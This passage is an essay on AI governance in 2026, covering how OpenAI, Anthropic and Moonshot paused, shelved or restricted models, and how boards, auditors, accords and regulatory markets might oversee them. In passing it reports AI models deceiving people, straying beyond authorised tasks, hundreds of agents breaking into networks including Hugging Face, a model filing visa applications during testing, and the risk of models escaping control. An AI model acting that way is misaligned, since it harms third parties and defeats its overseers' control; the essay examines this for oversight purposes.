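On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). A model at that level can attack well-defended critical systems or plan and carry out a whole cyberattack without human help. The company paused some of its work on Astra and delayed the wider release (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*).

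OpenAI then went further on 18 August, when it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run remained on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI, which suggests that the company did not stop only for appearances. 刘 reports that its revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed because Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter.

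But OpenAI had other reasons to stop. Its agents had just broken into its own network, so it would have wanted to secure its systems before starting more agents, even if it didn't care about harm to others. It also faced possible lawsuits and investigations over the attack. Some sceptics suggested that a laboratory could cite safety as its reason for stopping a training run that was going badly, and 刘 notes that outsiders can hardly tell which reason is the real one. Altman also said that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon, and that the slowdown would affect later ones.

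Most of these explanations fit the two-week pause better than what followed. Securing a network explains two weeks without training, but it less easily explains why OpenAI kept the largest run on hold afterwards while using smaller ones to study the models' behaviour. The reason OpenAI gave also deserves some weight. The Critical level requires safeguards while a model is still in development, and OpenAI acted before it had confirmed that Astra had reached that level. By contrast, in February, with GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated a condition it could not reliably measure as unmet. The break-in seems to have changed how OpenAI treats uncertainty, at least for a time.

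### A model that OpenAI did not release

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' summary, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

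This decision comes close to refuting the claim that companies always break expensive promises. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra when it was nearly finished and had a planned release month, even though the company faced strong competition and was short of revenue. Reporting on the same decision, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) quotes Joshua Saxe, a security executive, who thinks OpenAI has cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its own infrastructure. In this case, at least, OpenAI let competitors go first.

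The case falls short of the counterexample in two respects. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited weeks rather than months. Businesses also have little use for an agent that deceives them and does things it was told not to do, so OpenAI may have judged that GPT-6.1 Astra would sell badly or would do something in a customer's network that led to a lawsuit. Jain referred to the company's standards, but the reports do not identify a published threshold that required the decision. If OpenAI named the test and the score, outsiders could tell whether its framework had required the decision or its managers had simply disliked the product.

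### Anthropic limits access to Mythos

Anthropic made a different choice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, such as large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

The restriction meant giving up sales to the general public, and it addressed a danger to people who were not Anthropic's customers. That makes it better evidence than fixing a product that annoys paying customers. Still, Anthropic lost less than it would have by shelving the model, because it kept the selected organisations as customers, could still use the model internally and could widen access at any time. The announcement also advertised how capable the model was. Very large models are also expensive to run, and a company short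 of chips might have limited access anyway.

Anthropic stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Going beyond its own rules can count in the company's favour, but the case therefore offers little evidence of whether Anthropic keeps its promises when they do constrain it. Outsiders also cannot use the policy to predict decisions like this one, including the next.

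### The Pentagon's terms

The decision that most visibly hurt Anthropic's business came in February 2026. Its contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

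The contract was worth at most about 1.2% of what Anthropic took in during the first half of 2026. The supply-chain label could have cost the company far more, and Anthropic could not remove it by quietly changing its mind. The government had threatened these consequences beforehand, so Anthropic knew it was risking more than one contract.

The refusal also brought benefits. Claude rose to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States, and employees who had joined for the mission had a reason to stay. But the refusal is still harder to explain as calculation than any other act discussed here, because Anthropic probably could not have counted on enough new subscribers to make up for a hostile government, and rivals could have gotten the same publicity by refusing too.

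The Pentagon dispute doesn't show that Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model, because it concerned what a customer could do with Claude, not whether Anthropic had tested it well enough. Anthropic's new policy, which dropped the old pause commitment, took effect two days before the company publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. Within a week, it gave up a promise about its own development but kept another at considerable risk, possibly because pausing alone might let a rival build a better model, while refusing the Pentagon would not.

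### Six weeks, announced after the share sale

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

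By the end of July, Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, according to 刘, or about $1.25 billion a week. If its next model would have added a tenth to sales, a six-week delay would cost the company roughly $750 million in sales, less than 1% of the $81 billion it had just raised from investors. The loss could be much larger if a rival released its model first and customers left for good.

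Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Announcing it before the sale would have been stronger evidence of its commitment to safety, because buyers could have offered less for the shares. Amodei wrote only that the company had "recently decided" on the higher standard, which doesn't show whether it decided before the sale. But a company that cared only about its share price had little reason to announce a delay, since it could have started training in January without telling anyone.

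Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and other projects. This could slow the company more than the delay does, since those employees would otherwise have been improving several models at once. But managers can move them back, probably without outsiders noticing.

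### What the delay does to the pace of AI

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group run by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated that Anthropic's delay slows the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group used its model of how AI could speed up AI research to compare when a milestone arrives with and without the delay, and the results ranged widely.

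The estimate is small mainly because Anthropic has postponed one training run but not its research. Researchers continue to find better methods during the delay, and the run that starts in January can use them. They do lose the help of a stronger model for a few weeks. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic's other new measure has a larger effect in these models. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Each wait interrupts the loop in which one model helps to build the next, so the delays add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any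 human.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, if the wait is 60–90 days |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, if the wait is 60–90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, if the wait is 60 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are fairly short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The figures also assume that the wait lasts throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, whereas Anthropic has promised an experiment that it can end.

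Both sets of figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so their agreement adds little confidence. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown, so it has reason to describe a short one as inadequate. Even so, the broad conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a six-week pause in one run is far shorter than that. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power, starting in January 2027, would gain about a year.

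The estimate of two to three days can be a poor measure of what the delay achieves. Anthropic said it wanted to secure the weights and improve alignment, and it gets the full six weeks for that work. If the new protections prevent a theft, they may be worth far more than a few days' delay in capabilities. But if the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, it is a weaker signal, because it cost the company less than Amodei's phrase "very substantial" suggests.

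### Moonshot removes hacking material

The Chinese developer Moonshot made a model less capable instead of delaying it. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Security professionals use such skills for defence, so Moonshot may have lost customers. The new model is still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous one, which scored 33%.

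Moonshot published the weights in November, so it cannot recall the model. Changing the training data was therefore more useful than adding a filter, which anyone with the weights could remove, though users can still try to teach the model what Moonshot left out. The company may also have wanted to reassure governments that were considering restrictions on Chinese models, but it gave a figure for the loss, which few companies do. The case weakens the claim that Chinese developers will never accept a loss for safety even if American ones do.

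### What the executives ask for

The leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic now say the industry should slow down, or be able to do so. *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that Amodei and Pachocki signed, has grown to 1,386 signatories. It does not commit any company to slow down, so a company that intended to race regardless could let its staff sign too. One signatory comments that pacing "works only if it is done internationally".

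Amodei has attached conditions to most of his own proposals. In September he set out three steps:

1. companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee;
2. democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI;
3. the United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and has begun to carry it out, according to Amodei. The other two depend on governments. His November essay also outlines legislation that would, among other things, block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

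Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days if the law binds everyone, but Anthropic has adopted 14 days on its own. The difference roughly indicates how much caution the company thinks is practical while its rivals are free to hurry. Anthropic has not promised to lengthen the wait or delay another training run if those rivals refuse to follow. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it thought safe AI was impossible rests on the company's own judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

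Altman has been less specific. He said in August that the industry would eventually have to cooperate on shared safety standards, and that OpenAI would act alone until they existed, according to 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). He also said OpenAI would act if it felt capabilities were outpacing safety. OpenAI backed this up by acting alone that month. But Altman did not say how long it would hold a model back if rivals kept going, and the company's framework still contains its exception for careless competitors.

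Anton Leicht, who with Dominik Hermle predicted in 2024 that companies would discard inconvenient frameworks, thinks the calls are hard to judge because nobody has settled what pacing means. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) points out that favouring pacing is easy, but defending any of the flawed ways of doing it is much harder. A company can therefore support the idea for years while objecting to every actual proposal.

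Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes Amodei's plan to block models that lack adequate safety. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. If companies must make that case under pressure to continue, he expects auditors to approve weak arguments, and dangerous development would go on "with a stamp of approval". He would rather slow research before models become dangerous. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, but limiting it would also hold back harmless research.

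Lifland goes further than Amodei on China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal, resuming only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the six-week delay sets Anthropic back by six weeks, it uses up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Amodei has not said how much more of it he would give up.

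OpenAI and Anthropic could make their appeals much more credible without waiting for a law. Either could offer to adopt a 60-day wait from a fixed date if the other did the same. As in the two-company example, each would gain from accepting, provided it could check that the other was waiting. Because the models would be in use only inside the companies, checking would require someone with access to both companies.

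## Boards, auditors and evaluators: what makes an overseer independent

An inspector with access to both OpenAI and Anthropic could tell each company whether the other was keeping to an agreed waiting period. Both companies would have to trust the inspector, and so would the public, which can't look inside either of them. Whether anyone should depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who appoints the overseer, and who can dismiss it?
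2. Who pays for its work?
3. What may it see?
4. May it publish what it finds?
5. Can it stop a release?

An overseer can be independent without power. A professor who publicly criticises model cards is independent of the company but cannot delay a launch. A company's own head of safety may be able to delay one, but may lose the job for doing so. Outsiders' access to information also tends to conflict with their freedom to publish, because a company will show more to those who have agreed to confidentiality.

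There is good evidence from another industry that how overseers are appointed and paid matters. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For some factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The regulator changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most.

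The table applies the five questions to six kinds of overseer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of that company's directors, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. METR tests models and investigates incidents. The British government's AI Security Institute does the same, with a stronger focus on national security. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, develops standards for auditing AI companies. The last row covers the auditors that six companies promised the White House they would hire.

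| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | May it publish? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Trustees choose their successors | Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares | Risk reports, and outside reviews that it requests | No stated duty to | Only through the directors it elects |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board, which overlaps heavily with the company's | Most of its wealth is OpenAI stock | The company's safety and security processes | No stated duty to | Yes, through its safety committee |
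| METR | Its own board, but a company must invite it in | Donors; companies supply free access | What the company agrees to show | Yes, sometimes after the company's review | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers | What the company agrees to show | Yes, if the government chooses | No |
| AVERI | Its own board | Donors | It does not itself carry out audits | Yes, its proposed standards | No |
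| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Not specified | Not specified | No |

### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's October prospectus leaves public shareholders with almost no control over the company, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). The Trust elects a majority of the board. On almost every other question, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company of their own. Their control ends if the number of co-founders in that company stays below three for 90 days.

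This arrangement weakens the critics' premise that investors will punish a company for waiting. Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in shares, but they cannot vote out the directors who approved it. The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing their vote. The pledges reduce their personal gain from a high share price, though the remaining 20% would still be worth a fortune.

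The case against the arrangement is that it removes one check on management without adding a strong enough replacement. Dario Amodei is chief executive and one of the founders who control the deciding share. The Trust's power has no end date, but under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. If the founders' votes count towards such a change, the trustees partly depend on the people they are supposed to oversee.

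The Trust also works slowly. Trustees who thought a model was too dangerous would have to persuade directors to act, or elect new directors, when the launch might be days away. In April, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, which is probably more useful from week to week. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment while the Trust was in place. The trustees may have agreed with the change or lacked the means to prevent it, and outsiders cannot tell which.

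### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI's history shows that a board may be unable to enforce a decision it has the legal power to make. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at stake, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board could not run the company without its staff, who could have continued their work elsewhere.

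OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the commercial company and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' profits. On paper, the committee has more power over a release than any other body in the table.

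Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the Foundation would use its control. At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who chaired the committee. Directors who had approved a launch plan on the company's board would be unlikely to overrule it on the Foundation's.

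The Foundation also had a stake of about 26% in the company. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the Foundation still held 26%, a halted release that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $36 billion. None of that money would have gone to the directors personally, but because the Foundation exists to give money away, they could easily persuade themselves that a delay would deprive medical research of funds.

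If the committee imposed a halt against management's wishes, that would largely answer these critics. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does not answer them, because the company's safety chief explained it in terms of company standards, and outsiders do not know whether the committee played any part.

### METR and the British institute

METR gets its income from donations, not from the companies. It says it takes no payment for evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. The distrust that Mills reported has more to do with personal ties and shared ideas than with money. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Evaluators and safety researchers inside the companies often know one another, worry about the same risks and may apply for each other's jobs.

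These ties could bias METR in either direction. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may soften their criticism, but people who have spent years worrying about catastrophe may also see it too readily. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in was not gentle; it found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack. OpenAI had more influence over what METR examined than over what it reported, because the company set the investigation's scope and excluded its own internal inquiry. Even if an evaluator reports honestly on everything it sees, limits like these can make a company look better than it should.

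An evaluator is also less independent when the company it evaluates must approve what it publishes. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. This is a fair way to protect trade secrets, but readers cannot see what the staff would have refused to approve, so a third party should settle disputes about what is secret.

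The UK AI Security Institute is in a stronger position because a company cannot cut its budget or replace its staff. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the institute published on 1 December 2026, reports tests of two OpenAI models with their safeguards switched off. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network, and its designers had secured it without planning any way in. Both models broke in without help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

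The institute also disclosed that the task was easier because no defenders were working against the models and an error in the setup had given them extra access at the start. Readers can use these facts to judge how far to trust the result, which the institute says supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical for cybersecurity. The institute's staff gain nothing from sales of the model, unlike a company that might publish the same figures in its own model card.

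OpenAI still had to cooperate, since an outsider cannot switch off a model's safeguards. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before the institute published its findings. The institute cannot force a company to hand over a model or delay a launch. It is independent of the companies but not of British ministers, who want AI firms to invest in the country and may prefer to keep some findings about hacking secret.

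### AVERI and access without disclosure

Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, launched AVERI in January 2026. It aims to help set standards for organisations that audit AI but does not carry out audits itself, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. In its founding framework, Brundage and 47 co-authors argue that a credible audit needs deep and secure access to information the company does not publish, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

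The framework defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest resembles current outside testing, in which testers examine one system for a limited time. At the highest, auditors would check continuously, using methods that could catch a company trying to deceive them. The levels would let an auditor state how much confidence a favourable report deserves. At present, a press release can use the term "independent assessment" for both a week of testing through the interface customers use and a month inside the company.

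In a pilot with Google DeepMind, AVERI tried to make it possible to test a model without the company handing over its weights or the evaluator handing over its test questions. A company that had the questions could train the model to answer them. MINT Research quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who write that in the pilot "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this to matter most for tests of hacking ability and for tests by governments, whose questions may themselves be secret.

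Methods like this could weaken a common excuse for refusing outside checks, that no one can inspect a model without exposing secrets. They leave open who hires the auditor and what happens after a bad result. AVERI also supported an Illinois law that will require outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, so it is helping to write standards for a market it lobbied to create. It has less to gain from this than an audit firm would, because it is a nonprofit that sells no audits.

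### Four layers and no penalty

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord is not limited to systems that surpass people, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon did not.

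Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company is to set up four layers:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. It pays particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that models do not hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
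2. **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The company partners with an independent body that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

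The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

Such a system might have helped at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The company had monitoring tools that it did not apply to the test, and an internal team assigned to check the controls could have noticed the gap. Employees whose warnings executives had set aside might have taken them to the board committee. An outside auditor would probably have helped less, unless it happened to be working there during the test.

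But the accord contains no penalty for companies that ignore it, and no body has the power to enforce it. Companies don't have to publish what the auditor finds, although the 2023 White House commitments included public reports on new models. The accord also sets no risk threshold and doesn't require companies to hold back a model that fails. The Seoul commitments of 2024 went further in this respect. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them.

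The third and fourth layers use the word "independent" without defining it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not establish who is qualified to carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be paid to judge them, or could accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the worst risks. Avani Desai's objection is sound, although her own firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from a rule requiring them. She also points out that an audit needs people who understand how models behave and people who know how to examine a company's evidence, and that these are seldom the same people.

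The fourth layer will mean different things at different companies. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace any director on the committee, even one who is independent in the sense of having no job at Meta.

### Whether the accord is a start

The accord's defenders mostly do not claim that it is enough. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and would not be the only thing the companies ever did, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Amodei also called it a start. The text allows for later laws that would make the steps compulsory, and the companies promised to take those steps in any case. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

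Trump went further and called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he expected the companies to police one another because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. Competitors do have a reason to expose each other's failures, and in the two-company example, watching each other could even keep both companies cautious. But the accord gives OpenAI and Anthropic no right to inspect each other, and they would need to see each other's tests to police them.

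Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after that summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability, regulation and a change to the race itself. Neither objection shows that the four layers are useless. Companies that have hired auditors and set up committees would find it easier to comply with a later law, and harder to argue that one was impractical. They could also cite the accord as a reason not to pass one. Trump's adviser David Sacks came close to this when he wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Basu took him to be declaring the job done.

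The administration has since set up a body to help carry out the accord. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. In mid-October it adopted a charter and told the companies to report incidents, warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

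*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the first deadlines, which the force and the companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene its board committee to review compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

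These dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, which was not possible under the September text. The order of the steps is odd, though, because a company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards, and it writes those standards itself.

### An audit is only as good as its standard

Suppose a software firm sells a three-year subscription for $3,600 and collects all the money in January. American accounting rules generally require the firm to record about $1,200 of revenue a year, because it owes the customer service for all three years. If the firm could write its own rule, it could record the full $3,600 at once and report three times as much revenue from the sale in the first year. An auditor who checked only whether the firm had followed its own rule would have to approve.

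The same can happen under the accord, where auditors assess whether controls work "as intended". A company might intend its filters to stop 60 of every 100 hacking requests. If an honest auditor finds that they stop 61, the company passes, although the hypothetical rule about practice networks would have required 99. Gallagher made this complaint about Anthropic's compliance framework, and argues more generally that auditing cannot fix a system with hollow standards.

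American financial accounting divides the work among several bodies:

| Task | Financial accounts | AI safety under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit | Each company, though the companies will meet to discuss common standards |
| Check the company | An outside audit firm | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Oversee the auditor inside the company | An independent audit committee of the board | An independent committee of the board |
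| Inspect the auditor from outside | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Nobody |
| Enforce the rules | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Nobody |

Every listed US company must have an independent audit committee or an equivalent, according to the accounting firm EY's guide for directors. The committee must monitor the outside auditor's qualifications and independence, according to Wachtell Lipton's *Audit Committee Guide* (2026). The accord's internal committee is modeled on this one, but the accord has nothing like the outside institutions that stop a company from choosing both the rules and who judges whether it has followed them.

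Companies pay their financial auditors, which would count against the auditors under the second of the five questions. Other safeguards compensate for this, but the United States added several of them only after a scandal. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the audit firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it objected to Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001, and the following year Congress set up the oversight board to inspect auditors and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Congress also required listed companies to fund the standard-setter, so that none could punish it by withholding money.

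AI companies could adopt some of this without a law by letting a board committee hire the auditor, forbidding the auditor to sell them anything else, and publishing the contract. Auditors would still lack a standard to audit against, and that is harder to create. Accountants have argued for generations about how to record a sale, even though the sale has already happened. An AI auditor has to judge whether a model could do something terrible that it has not yet done, using tests that the model may recognise. This is why Westover fears that auditors will approve weak arguments.

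Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, praises California's law for not prescribing how to make a model safe. He thinks the technology changes too quickly for legislators to know the best method, and that technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write technical standards but doubts that the companies should write them either. Accounting offers a middle way, since the body that sets its standards is neither a legislature nor a company that files accounts.

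Outsiders can start with modest checks while better standards develop. GovAI says in its *Annual Report 2025* that it has worked out how a third party could review whether a company is following its own safety framework. Such a review would not identify weak promises, but it could have caught xAI's breach of its limit on lying before the model went on sale.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments create a market in regulation. They first suggested the idea in 2019, before Anthropic existed. It works roughly as follows:

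1. The government decides what result it wants, for example that a model's safeguards let through no more than one hacking request in 100.
2. Private bodies develop ways to test for that result and help developers reach it. They apply to the government for a licence and must show that their methods work.
3. The law requires every developer to buy the services of a licensed body, but lets it choose which one.
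4. The licensed bodies compete to reach the result more cheaply or with less disruption.
5. The government checks how well they are doing, and can fine them or withdraw their licences.

The scheme is attractive because elected governments decide how much risk is acceptable, while specialists who can keep up with the technology work out how to measure it. Developers pay, so the specialists can be well paid without a large public budget. Clark's company, Anthropic, would be subject to the scheme, which gives him an interest in its design, though the regulator could also cost the company money.

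One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient checker. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that turned mortgages into bonds paid agencies to rate them and could switch agencies if they did not like the rating. Many bonds with the highest rating later lost most of their value. The problem would be even worse in the market for checking frontier models, which would have so few customers that a checker could hardly afford to lose one.

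Supporters reply that the government sets the required safety outcome, so checkers may compete on price and method but not on how much danger to allow. A checker that passes unsafe models can lose its licence and therefore all its clients. Whether that threat is enough to deter lax checking depends on how likely the government is to notice it.

Suppose a checker earns a profit of $20 million a year from each of three developers, and its licence is worth five years of that profit, or $300 million. By being lenient, it could attract two more developers and earn an extra $40 million this year. If the government withdraws the licence of any lenient checker it catches, leniency is profitable when the chance of being caught this year is below about 13% (40/300). These figures are invented and leave out fines, but they show that the government can deter leniency without catching every lenient checker,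 as long as it catches them fairly often.

That seems achievable for some results. To see whether a model's safeguards let through more than one hacking request in 100, officials could send it a few thousand requests and count how many get through. They could repeat some of the checkers' tests unannounced, as the regulator did in Gujarat, and publish each checker's error rate. They could also assign checkers to developers at random, which would stop developers from shopping for a checker but remove most of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

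A checker that was lenient about the risk of a pandemic or of a model escaping control would be much harder to catch. Such disasters are rare or have never happened, so a careless checker and a careful one could both go ten years without a failure. Withdrawing the careless checker's licence after a disaster would be too late to prevent the harm. For these risks, the government would have to judge checkers' methods instead of their results, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to buy from the market.

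No government has built a system like this for frontier AI. A waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own research would be a good first test, because the company's computers log which model handled each request. One licensed body with access to these logs at both OpenAI and Anthropic could tell whether either had broken a 60-day wait, and officials could then check a sample of the same logs. A company could falsify its logs, but the engineers who keep them would have to stay silent, which makes this harder than reinterpreting a vague threshold.

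## Laws, courts and public bodies: who could stop a release

A licensed body could demand those logs only if a law gave it the right, and neither California's law on frontier AI nor New York's does. Both mostly require companies to produce documents. Governments have five main legal tools for holding an AI company to its word:

1. Disclosure: the company must tell the public or an official about its models and accidents.
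2. A duty to follow its own safety framework, with a penalty if it does not.
3. Review before release: officials examine a model before customers get it.
4. Licensing: the company needs permission to train or release a model.
5. Liability: a court makes the company pay, or change its conduct, after it has harmed or misled someone.

Among the tools that work in advance, disclosure is the weakest and licensing is the strongest. Liability has no fixed rank because a lawsuit may cost a company anywhere from nothing to more than it owns.

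### What companies must disclose

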